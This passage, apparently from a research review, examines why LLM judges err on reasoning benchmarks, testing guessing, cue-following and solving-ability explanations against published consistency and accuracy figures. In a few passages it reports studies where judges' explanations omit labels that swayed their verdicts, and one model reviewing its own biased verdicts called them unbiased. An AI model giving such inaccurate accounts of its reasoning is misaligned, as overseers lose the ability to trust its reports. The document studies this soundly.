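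Reasoning would probably have made several of these judges more accurate, but its effect on stability is harder to predict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when they gave verdicts without a written explanation. On closely matched answers, the consistency of Qwen3-30B worsened by 52%, while that of stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same or improved. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell which of several instructions an answer follows. Reasoning improved correctness for every model tested with and without it, but it did not always reduce inconsistency, and the effect varied with the model and the kind of inconsistency.

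### Does "kappa deflation" reveal lucky agreement?

Norman and colleagues put most emphasis on a different result, which they call kappa deflation. On MT-Bench, each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than its raw agreement with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of items but had a kappa of only 0.511. Much of the agreement therefore seems to have come from luck, which would support the guessing view.

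Chance agreement cannot account for a gap that large. Norman and colleagues put expected agreement at about one third, because MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie). With that figure, the formula gives

κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77.

Even an expected agreement of one half would give a kappa of 0.70.

Ties probably explain part of the rest, because the 84.9% leaves out items that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. Suppose people called a tie on 15.5% of items and the judge never did. Observed agreement over all items would fall to 0.849 × 0.845, or 0.717. If the judge chose A and B equally often, and people did too when they had a preference, the agreement expected by chance would be 0.42. Kappa would then be about 0.51, as reported. In this example, kappa is low because the judge never calls ties, and the judge still agrees with people on 84.9% of the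 other items.

JudgeBench has no tied labels. With two equally common labels, kappa is one less than twice the accuracy, so the gap between accuracy and kappa equals the error rate. GPT-4o was wrong on 33.3% of pairs, and its reported gap was 35.8 points. Across all the judges, the average gap is 38.6 points on MT-Bench and about 24 on JudgeBench. If the gap measured guessing, judges would be guessing more about chat than about reasoning.

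Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench but had a lower kappa, 0.841 against 0.875. This is probably because the accuracy scores also leave out pairs on which the judge called a tie or gave an unusable reply. If so, and if the labels are balanced, accuracy over all 350 pairs would be roughly 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94% for Claude Opus 4.6, both still far above chance.

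### From summaries to chat

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured only how consistent each judge's verdicts were across repeated runs. They ran each of three open judges three times per item at a temperature of 0.6 and computed Krippendorff's alpha across the runs.

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

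All three judges were less stable on MT-Bench, and none reached the usual threshold of 0.8 on either benchmark. Haldar and Hockenmaier call the judges "extremely volatile" on MT-Bench.

The comparison is weak evidence about reasoning, though. On SummaC a judge gives a yes-or-no answer about one summary, while on MT-Bench it compares two conversations and may call a tie. The two alphas also weight disagreements differently, since all disagreements count equally on SummaC, but on MT-Bench a change from one winner to the other counts more than a change from a winner to a tie.

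MT-Bench is also not a test of hard reasoning. Even on its maths questions, the judge did not have to solve the problem, because Haldar and Hockenmaier included reference answers in the prompt. They acknowledge that they did not compare their results with self-reliability on more objective tasks.

The settings seem to matter more than the task. Qwen3-32B gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items, so at least 26% of its pairs of runs disagreed. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen 3 8B disagreed with itself on only 0.8% of MT-Bench reruns. The models and prompts differed, but a likely reason for most of the gap is temperature, which was 0.6 in one study and 0 in the other. Neither study found as large a difference between tasks.

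SummEval provides a counterexample. The DeepSeek and Qwen judges' repeated ratings agreed well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low reliability for fluency, which covers grammar, spelling and word choice. Rating fluency requires no problem-solving, whereas checking factual consistency means comparing each claim with the source article. If failed reasoning were the main cause of instability, ratings of factual consistency should have been less stable than ratings of fluency.

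A judge may reliably repeat its own rating of factual consistency while other judges give quite different ratings. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open models rate the same 1,600 SummEval summaries once each. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the judge and the criterion. They classed a summary as hard to rate on a criterion if the judges' average deviation from the prediction was above the overall median. 75% of summaries were hard to rate for factual consistency, compared with 49% for fluency and 35% for coherence.

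Comparing tasks within a single benchmark avoids some of the differences in format. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that, on MT-Bench, maths and reasoning were harder for all the models tested, while agreement tended to be higher on writing and extraction. This result concerns agreement, though, and a judge whose verdicts are stable can still disagree with people.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) compares identical runs on programming tasks at three levels of difficulty. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the two runs agreed most often on easy problems and less often on medium and hard ones, in almost every condition. This comes closer to supporting the view that judges guess, because the type of task stays the same and only the difficulty changes. However, the pattern is not universal. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B was exactly consistent across repeats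 97.3% of the time, although its ratings of reasoning answers had almost no correlation with people's.

### Small judges that were steadiest on reasoning

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, found the opposite of what the guessing view predicts. They took 55 questions, one from each category, from BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and MT-Bench. Five small models answered each question, and three other small models (Starling 7B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Llama 3 8B) picked the best answer. Each judge repeated every choice 100 times with the answers in a fixed order, at five temperatures from 0 to 1.

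They summarised the results with McDonald's omega, a measure from psychological testing. It estimates how much of the variation in repeated judgments reflects a stable underlying verdict rather than noise. A value of 1 means no noise, and values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable.

At temperature 0 the verdicts never changed, so every omega was 1. Three judges at the four higher temperatures gave 12 comparisons of the three question sources, and BIG-Bench Hard had the highest omega in all 12.

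| Question source | Lowest omega | Highest omega |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench (general chat) | 0.42 | 0.73 |

For at least half of the BIG-Bench Hard questions, none of the five answers was right, and no question had more than two right answers, so the judges cannot have been steady there by repeatedly finding the right answer. On SQuAD, all five answers were usually right, and Schroeder and Wood-Doughty think the judges struggled to choose between several good ones.

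The values themselves are hard to interpret. If every run reflects the underlying verdict equally strongly (λ) and has the same error variance (θ), omega for n runs is

ω = nλ² / (nλ² + θ).

An omega of 0.70 over 100 runs would then imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between any two runs. That seems far too low for a model at temperature 0.25, so the software may have calculated a different version of omega. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also treated all replies without a verdict as one extra response category, which makes a judge that often fails to answer look more reliable. The MT-Bench results rest on only eight questions, one per category.

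These were also weak judges, even for 2024. But if judges guess when they evaluate reasoning, weak judges should be the most likely to do so, and these judges' verdicts were more stable on reasoning than on chat.

### A few items cause most of the instability

A judge that occasionally changes its verdict on every question can have the same average flip rate as one that is consistent on most questions but erratic on a few. Yagubyan's 29 questions show the second pattern. On average, 13.6% of runs fell outside the majority verdict, but the median question had a rate of only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on ten.

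For each judge, eight questions had rates above 20%. Those eight account for about three quarters of all the runs outside the majority, according to the question-by-question results.

The highest rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. The rate could exceed 50% only because there were three possible verdicts. On this question, a tie was the most common verdict, with 44% of the runs, and the other 56% were split between the two answers.

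The results by category give the guessing view some support. On the nine coding, maths and reasoning questions, the average rate was 23% for GPT-4o-mini and 25% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 9% for each judge on the other 20 questions. Yagubyan did not group the questions this way, but tested for differences among all ten categories and found no statistically significant difference for either judge. With two to four questions per category, though, the test had little chance of finding one.

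Difficulty does not explain the pattern well. The dataset includes four questions that Yagubyan classes as hard or ambiguous, and the average rate on them was only about 5% for both judges. Each judge had eight unstable questions, but only two were the same for both, about as many as expected if each set had been drawn at random. On one maths question, 46% of GPT-4o-mini's runs fell outside the majority, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times. A sample of 29 questions is too small to show whether some questions lead any judge to guess.

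Ayyagari found a similar concentration on a much larger scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons ten times each, and its verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of them. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark with 805 prompts, the figure was 13.5%. Among the Arena-Hard comparisons where the verdict changed, about a quarter had just one run that differed from the other nine. Half were split 7 to 3 or more evenly, which is only about 6% of all the Arena-Hard comparisons.

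The share of unstable items depends heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a repeat disagreement rate of 0.13% on Arena-Hard, which implies that its verdict changed at least once on only about 0.4% of comparisons. Stored responses may have lowered that figure. Norman and colleagues turned response storage off and found that the same model disagreed with itself on 6.5% of MT-Bench reruns.

A stable score doesn't show that the judge understood the item. On MT-Bench, Ayyagari had judges score each follow-up answer without seeing the first half of the conversation, so a judge might have to rate a revision without seeing the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed at least once over ten runs on 17.7% of these answers, compared with 11.4% of first answers. Missing context made the scores less stable, but more than four fifths of the follow-up scores still never changed.

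### Whether judges guess on some items

These results rule out the claim that judges guess on every reasoning problem. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that judges work out some items and guess on the rest, and that hard benchmarks contain more items on which they guess. There are two ways to test this claim against the published figures.

One way to test whether judges guess is to take majority votes. If a judge's runs on an unstable item are coin tosses, the majority of three runs is also a coin toss, and voting will not make the judge more accurate. On SummaC, voting did improve accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier report balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones. Voting raised it from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. For the DeepSeek and Qwen judges, the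 vote beat even the best single run, so their unstable verdicts must have leaned towards the right answer on balance. The gains are small, and SummaC is not a reasoning benchmark, so the same experiment on JudgeBench would be more informative.

The other test uses the JudgeBench figures from Norman and colleagues. It assumes, as in the calculation for GPT-4o, that a judge knows the answer for some pairs and guesses at random on the rest, with a separate guess for each order. Its error rate should then equal its order flip rate, because both are half the share of pairs it guesses on.

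The error rate and the order flip rate differed by less than four percentage points for 12 of the 17 judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 16.9% and an order flip rate of 16.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rates were 8.0% and 8.5%, and for Qwen 3 8B they were 35.5% and 36.7%. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed on about a third of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about a sixth.

The match is the best support for the guessing view in these stability figures, but other explanations fit too. Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict when the prompt stayed the same, so if it was guessing, its guesses were fixed for each order rather than random on each run. A judge that picked the first answer whenever it was unsure, and also made a certain number of stable mistakes, could also have matching rates. The comparison is also approximate, because the error rates come from a single order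 and may leave out ties.

Five judges do not fit. GPT-4o-mini flipped more often than it erred, as a judge would if it leaned towards one position or had partial knowledge of some answers. The other four erred more often than they flipped:

- GPT-5.4-mini: 30.4% errors, 19.6% flips
- Llama 3.3 70B: 33.6% errors, 25.3% flips
- GPT-5.4: 18.8% errors, 10.5% flips
- GPT-4.1: 24.9% errors, 18.1% flips

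Like Skywork's 8B critic, these four judges chose the wrong answer in both orders more often than they would have by guessing at random each time. Either fixed preferences or misleading features of the wrong answers could explain this.

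## The case that judges follow cues other than correctness

Misleading cues, such as length, polish or a confident tone, could explain why GPT-5.4 and several other judges so often chose the same wrong answer in both orders.

In its strongest form, this view holds that judges' mistakes on reasoning problems are predictable, unlike those of a judge that guesses at random. Someone who knows which model wrote an answer, or how it reads, should be able to predict the verdict, and different judges should accept the same wrong answers.

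### Right answers from weak models

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, looked for such patterns in judgments of maths answers. Their study, which appeared at a workshop in July 2025, used eight open models both to write the answers and to judge them. The models ranged from Gemma 2 2B, which is tiny, to Qwen 2.5 72B. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school word problems), AQUA-RAT (254 multiple-choice questions) and the two hardest levels of MATH (1,516 competition problems). The procedure had four steps:

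1. Each model wrote two worked solutions to every question.
2. The team paired the solutions in all 36 combinations of models, including pairs in which one model wrote both.
3. Each of the eight models judged every pair in both orders. The prompt told it to compare the answers in detail and then choose one of four verdicts: both right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right.
4. The team compared the verdicts with the answer key and averaged the accuracy over the two orders.

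When both answers were right, the four best judges judged both correct more than 95% of the time. They were least accurate when both were wrong. When exactly one was right, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 78% of the time on GSM8K, 66% on AQUA-RAT and 72% on MATH.

Those averages hide a wide spread. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy depended heavily on which model had the right answer, as these examples show.

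| Model with the right answer | Model with the wrong answer | Dataset | Correct verdicts | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | 94.6% | 1,655 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B | AQUA-RAT | 62.5% | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH | 49.5% | 206 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | 42.3% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 15.0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 14.5% | 62 |

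For pairs of different models, the gap between their overall maths scores accounted for more than 78% of the variation in a judge's accuracy. When the generally weaker model had the right answer, judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards stronger models, and suggest that these models word their answers more convincingly.

A score below 20% can be consistent with guessing, even though a judge that picked among the four verdicts with equal probability would score 25%. Llama 3.1 70B declared a single winner in only about 40% of its verdicts, so a guesser that did so equally often would name the right winner about 20% of the time. The lowest scores also come from very few questions, since the counts include both orders and 20 judgments therefore represent about ten questions. A guesser that averages 20% could easily get three verdicts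 right out of 20, or nine out of 62.

A verdict of "both right" also counts as a mistake here, and it was the most common verdict, so the low scores don't show that judges preferred the wrong answers. The judge may also have been guessing, since a problem that a strong model gets wrong is likely to be hard for the judge too.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of who wrote an answer from the effect of the problem's difficulty more cleanly. They had 15 models mark single answers as correct or incorrect. To compare how well judges caught different writers' mistakes, they used only problems on which every writer had produced at least one wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If it had guessed on the problems it could not solve, it should have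 rejected similar shares from both.

In case studies by Zhou and colleagues, weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason coherently from it. Judges seem to catch obvious errors and accept wrong answers that are internally consistent. On hard language-reasoning questions, the average of their accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong ones fell below 50%. A guesser would score 50% on that measure however often it judged answers correct, so something was pulling the judges towards wrong verdicts, perhaps a misleading cue or the judge's own wrong solution.

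Judges also tend to err toward accepting answers. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that in 60% to 65% of their errors, its three best small judges accepted a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. This is a weaker sign of cue-following, because a judge that answered "correct" whenever it was unsure would produce the same pattern.

### Predicting verdicts from wording

Stephan and colleagues also tried to predict verdicts without doing any maths. For each of the four largest judges, they split the verdicts into training and test sets and described the answers in two ways. One was to count the words in each answer, giving more weight to words that few other answers contain (TF-IDF). The other was to replace every word with its part of speech and count sequences of five to 13 tags, such as a determiner followed by a noun, a verb and so on. They computed these features for each answer separately,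 then joined the two answers' lists.

They then trained two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest of 1,500 decision trees, to predict the judge's verdict from those lists. The table shows the percentage of verdicts predicted correctly by the better classifier for each description and by a rule that always predicts the judge's most common verdict, which was "both right" for all four.

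| Judge | Always "both right" | Parts of speech | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.9 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.2 | 72.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.6 | 70.2 | 72.3 |

The right baseline for the headline range of 70% to 75% is therefore the simple rule's 50% to 55%, not the 25% of a four-way guess. The word features still closed 40% to 50% of the gap between the rule and perfect prediction, and even the parts of speech added 15 to 22 points. If the verdicts were random, these features could not have improved on the rule.

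But a perfect judge's verdicts would also be partly predictable from wording. School word problems read differently from competition problems, and both answers to the school problems are usually right. Models also have recognisable styles. Gemma 2 2B solved 7% of the MATH problems and Qwen 2.5 72B solved 74%, so a classifier that recognised their styles could often predict which answer was correct. A fairer test would train the same classifiers on the answer key and check whether the judge's verdicts are easier to predict than the correct ones.

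Stephan and colleagues describe splitting the judgments into training and test sets. Each answer appears in several pairs, so the classifiers had probably seen many of the test answers during training, which may also have helped them. The result shows that verdicts are far from random, but not how much of the pattern comes from style and how much from correctness.

### Adding a cue to a wrong answer

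A direct test is to change the cue while keeping the content the same. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used another model to make wrong answers more appealing and right ones less appealing. To test formatting, they added neat equations and step headings to wrong maths solutions and left the right ones as plain text. In other tests, they made wrong answers to factual questions sound certain or added invented citations to them. The team also ran an existing test of whether judges favour longer maths answers. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer.

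| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (maths) | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Length (maths) | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Certain tone (facts) | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Invented citations (facts) | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Judges rarely chose formatting over correctness, which is evidence against the view that they follow cues in general. However, the formatting test used school maths, which models like these can usually solve, and cues should matter more when a judge cannot find the answer. Invented citations reduced accuracy much more, presumably because a judge can't check a claim about the world by calculation. When the prompt warned about fake authority, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on the pairs with invented citations rose from 78.8% to 90.6%, so the citations probably caused many of its errors.

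Another possible cue is the judge's own style. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested whether judges favour their own answers in maths, factual questions and code, where an answer key can show whether the preference is deserved. Judges sometimes preferred their own wrong answers to right ones, particularly on questions they answered badly.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and, as a control, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, so that the judge had no answer of its own to prefer. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B gave its own wrong answers an average 48% chance of beating the alternative, and other models' wrong answers about 50%.

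Averaged over the judges, the control removed 99% of the apparent self-preference on MATH500 and 90% across all the datasets. Judges recognising their own style therefore explains little of the apparent self-preference, and the nearly even odds for Qwen 2.5 3B look a lot like guessing. Some self-preference remained on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

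### Different judges making the same mistakes

If judges share a bias toward certain wrong answers, they should make the same mistakes on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to health questions, using physicians' labels of whether each reply met particular criteria. Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning, made 92 errors. On those items, three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time.

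Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the expected rate under independence, 27.5%, from how often each LLM judge gave that wrong verdict on other replies with the same criterion and correct label. This accounts for a judge's general habits, such as saying yes too often, but not for the difficulty of a particular reply.

Difficulty could explain most of the excess. The verdicts are yes-or-no, so if the LLM judges had guessed at random on every reply that Jev got wrong, they would have repeated about half of its errors. They repeated 55.8%, which is only slightly more.

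Jev's most confident errors are harder to explain that way. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the six wrong yeses and six wrong noes with the most extreme probabilities. The LLM judges repeated these errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, when ten were expected. A shared habit of saying yes cannot be the reason, because the judges repeated the wrong noes, like the wrong yeses, in at least 14 of 18 verdicts. The physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 labels, so the errors were probably not just matters of opinion.

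HealthBench mostly tests whether a reply does what a criterion requires. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied errors that judges share on tasks that require inference. In one task, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In another, AlphaNLI, they choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. The correct label in each case is the majority view of 100 people.

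All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items from the first task. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Guessing on the hard items does not explain the number either. Nine judges choosing among three labels at random would all be wrong with probability (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%, so even guessing on every item would have produced only about 26 such items. The judges clearly guessed less than that, since each got between 64% and 72% right. About half of the shared errors came from answering "contradiction" too often.

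Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. On AlphaNLI they were equivalent to about 2.5. The panel's majority was right on 88.7% of items there, while its best member was right on 91.2%.

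Kohli also tested whether difficulty, measured by disagreement among people, could explain the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. It explained at most about a third of the shortfall on any of the three datasets. However, this measure may miss items that are easy for people but hard for models.

Stronger judges share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, which mixes maths with other kinds of question. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). If the judges had tossed coins on the same hard pairs, this figure would be at most 50%. The excess is modest, and wrong labels in the benchmark could contribute to it, because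 accurate judges would all appear wrong on a mislabelled pair.

### What judges write about their verdicts

A judge's written explanation may not mention a cue that affected its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by labelling answers as written by a human, an expert or a language model, or as dating from 1950. Swapping the labels changed some verdicts, more often for GPT-4o than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The explanations rarely mentioned the labels and typically cited the quality of the content instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) compares the share of verdicts that change when labels are swapped with the share of explanations that mention the labels.

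A judge's explanation can change to fit a label even when its verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries written by language models with summaries from older software. They showed each pair without labels, with true labels, with reversed labels and with meaningless badges of quality. Where a judge gave the same verdict with reversed labels as with none, they measured how much its explanation had changed, and found that explanations shifted to fit the labels. The effect was much smaller when the judge had to record its evidence, with quotations from the source, before giving a verdict.

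These experiments used labels attached to the text, which are easier to ignore than the fluency of a long derivation. They show that a judge's explanation can leave out something that influenced the verdict, but not how often this happens with maths solutions.

Asking the judge to review its own verdict does not reliably reveal a cue's influence either. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the answer with invented citations in 106 of 500 pairs. When Yin and colleagues had it check those verdicts for bias, it corrected only 28. In its reviews, the model typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled the original verdict unbiased.

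However, when a model doesn't mention a cue, that alone is weak evidence that its reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint that influenced it. A model can also mention a hint only to reject it, so a word search is not enough to identify real acknowledgements. The paper used a second model to detect them and compared its judgments with those of human annotators. When gpt-oss-20b reported an acknowledgement, it was right only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

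The explanation affects the judgment, since leaving it out made most judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* less consistent.

### When a cue is good evidence

A judge can do well by following a cue other than correctness. On MATH, Llama 3.1 70B solved 47% of the problems and Gemma 2 2B solved 7%. Gemma alone was right on about 31 problems, so a judge that always sided with Llama would be correct on about 95% of the pairs with exactly one right answer, but wrong every time that answer was Gemma's. A judge that can't check the maths and sensibly relies on style would likewise give low scores to right answers from weak models.

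This also fits the results of Stephan and colleagues. Their large judges always identified the better of two models when verdicts were added up over a whole dataset. But using a judge to select an answer to each question improved on the better model by less than one percentage point on average. Style helps a judge tell which model is stronger, but it helps much less in finding the questions the stronger model gets wrong.

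JudgeBench removes most of this help, because both answers in a pair come from one model. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for information that 50 judges had but did not use. On RewardBench 2, the judges' verdicts were right 62% of the time, and the best kind of probe was right 91% of the time. On JudgeBench, the figures were 52% and 55%. The judges apparently had little information about which answer was right. This fits guessing, but it also fits following arbitrary cues, which would be no more related to correctness than coin tosses are.

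### Separating cues from coin tosses

Suppose every judge on a panel can work out the right answer in the same 50 of 100 pairs. In the other 50, the judges can't tell which answer is right, and any cue they follow points to the right one half the time. Each judge then scores 75% on average, whether it guesses at random or follows a cue in those 50 pairs. The table shows what else each account predicts.

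| On the 50 unknown pairs, a judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Preferences that change after a swap | Errors that a second judge repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Follows a shared cue in the text | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Picks the first answer | 0 | 50 | 100% in the same order |
| Follows the cue on 30 and tosses a coin on 20 | 10 | 10 | 80% |

A majority vote would leave every panel in the table at 75%, so if voting improves accuracy, the judges must have had partial information.

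Results from repeated runs fit the mixed account best, since Yagubyan found that instability was concentrated in a few questions. Runs at temperature 0 are less informative because they remove most of the randomness from the judge's choices.

Swapping the order of the two responses gives further evidence that judges follow cues other than correctness. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, Shaik and colleagues found that a judge's original verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time when its preference stayed the same after the swap, and 47% to 51% of the time when its preference changed. A stable preference was therefore some evidence that the verdict was correct, though at least 31% of stable verdicts were wrong.

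The changes were also partly predictable. When the verdict flipped for only one of two pairs, a probe that read Qwen3-8B's internal activity just before its first verdict was right 85% of the time about which one. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 62%. So whether a verdict survives a swap depends partly on something already present in the model before it names a winner.

For panels, the table's reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often shared cues decide the unknown pairs. If judges follow a shared cue on a fraction c of these pairs and guess at random on the rest, a second judge repeats a share (1 + c)/2 of the first judge's errors. This puts c at about 12% from the 55.8% on HealthBench, about 20% from the 60% for the three strongest judges, and 78% from Jev's most confident errors. These estimates are too low if the second judge knew the answers to some items that the first got wrong.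 But c would also include cases in which both judges tried to solve the problem and made the same mistake.

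## The case that a judge is limited by what it can solve

The third view holds that a judge mostly finds the better answer by solving the problem itself. Its verdicts are then informative on problems it can solve and unreliable on harder ones. Two judges that make the same mistake in solving a problem will pick the same wrong answer, even if neither guesses or follows a cue. On this view, a judge that scores at chance on one set of problems may still do well on easier ones, and a stronger judge may do well on the same set.

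In the earlier example, a judge compares a short answer of 19 with a long answer of 20 for the number of integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. A judge that counts 19 picks the right answer. A judge that miscounts and gets 20 picks the wrong one in both orders, and will do so every time it repeats the mistake. A judge that gets 18 disagrees with both answers, so it has to guess or choose on some other ground, such as style. The third view therefore overlaps with the other two, because it can predict where a judge will fail but not what the judge will do there.

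### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves, then compared the results with the same models' scores as judges under two-order scoring. The table gives percentages, with the category scores rounded.

| Model and task | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, solving | 49 | 53 | 59 | 74 | 54.57 |
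| GPT-4o, judging | 51 | 54 | 75 | 60 | 56.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving | 61 | 62 | 61 | 88 | 64.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging | 62 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, solving | 48 | 63 | 68 | 67 | 57.71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judging | 56 | 54 | 70 | 50 | 56.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, solving | 33 | 43 | 38 | 64 | 40.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging | 49 | 43 | 64 | 26 | 47.14 |

(The paper prints Llama's solving scores for reasoning and maths the other way round, but only this order gives whole numbers of questions.)

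Three of the four models had judging scores within two points of their solving scores, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the scores were further apart in maths and coding. Together, the four models judged 69% of the maths pairs correctly and solved 56% of the maths questions, while in coding they judged 50% of the pairs correctly and solved 73% of the questions.

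Similar totals don't show that a model judges well on the questions it can solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 226 of the 350 questions and judged 225 of the pairs correctly, but it could have done both on as few as 101 questions.

JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, so GPT-4o's solving score was likely to fall in the middle. The other three models' results are better evidence because their answers did not determine which questions were kept. One of those models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, has the largest gap between solving and judging.

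Solving and judging also have different chance levels. A solver that guesses on a ten-option question is right 10% of the time, and one that writes a random program is almost never right. A judge that guesses can score anywhere from 0% to 50% under two-order scoring, depending on how it guesses. The earlier formula, (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level), makes the two comparable by estimating the share of items a model gets right without guessing. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o's share as a solver was about 43%. Its share as a judge was about 34% if it guessed at random in each order, 51% if it always guessed the first answer, and 1% if its guesses followed an arbitrary preference that stayed the same in both orders. Its raw scores were close, at 49% for solving and 51% for judging, but the share it got right without guessing may have been much lower for judging than for solving,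 or somewhat higher.

In coding, the same correction can only widen the solvers' lead, because solvers have almost no chance of being right by guessing. The judges' lead in maths is less secure. If the judges picked at random when unsure and never called a tie, GPT-4o judged 67% of the maths pairs correctly without guessing, still above its 59% as a solver, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for only 55%, below its 61% as a solver.

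### Pairs made from Claude's answers

A second version of the benchmark gives clearer evidence that scores depend on the combination of judge and problem. Tan and colleagues repeated their procedure with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, and obtained 270 pairs. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 56.6% to 53.9%, and it was the best judge on the new set.

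The new set contains relatively more knowledge questions, but that accounts for only about half a point of Claude's drop, based on its category scores on the first set. Tan and colleagues suggest that Claude reasons better and so writes pairs that are harder to tell apart, but harder pairs alone would have hurt both judges without reversing their ranking. Each judge led on the questions that the other had answered inconsistently, Claude by nearly eight points and GPT-4o by nine.

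The third view predicts this result. But both the questions and the answers changed between the two sets, so the result also fits a narrower explanation, that a model finds its own mistakes unusually plausible. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to give Claude another model's answers to the questions Claude finds hard.

### What happens when the judge can't answer the question

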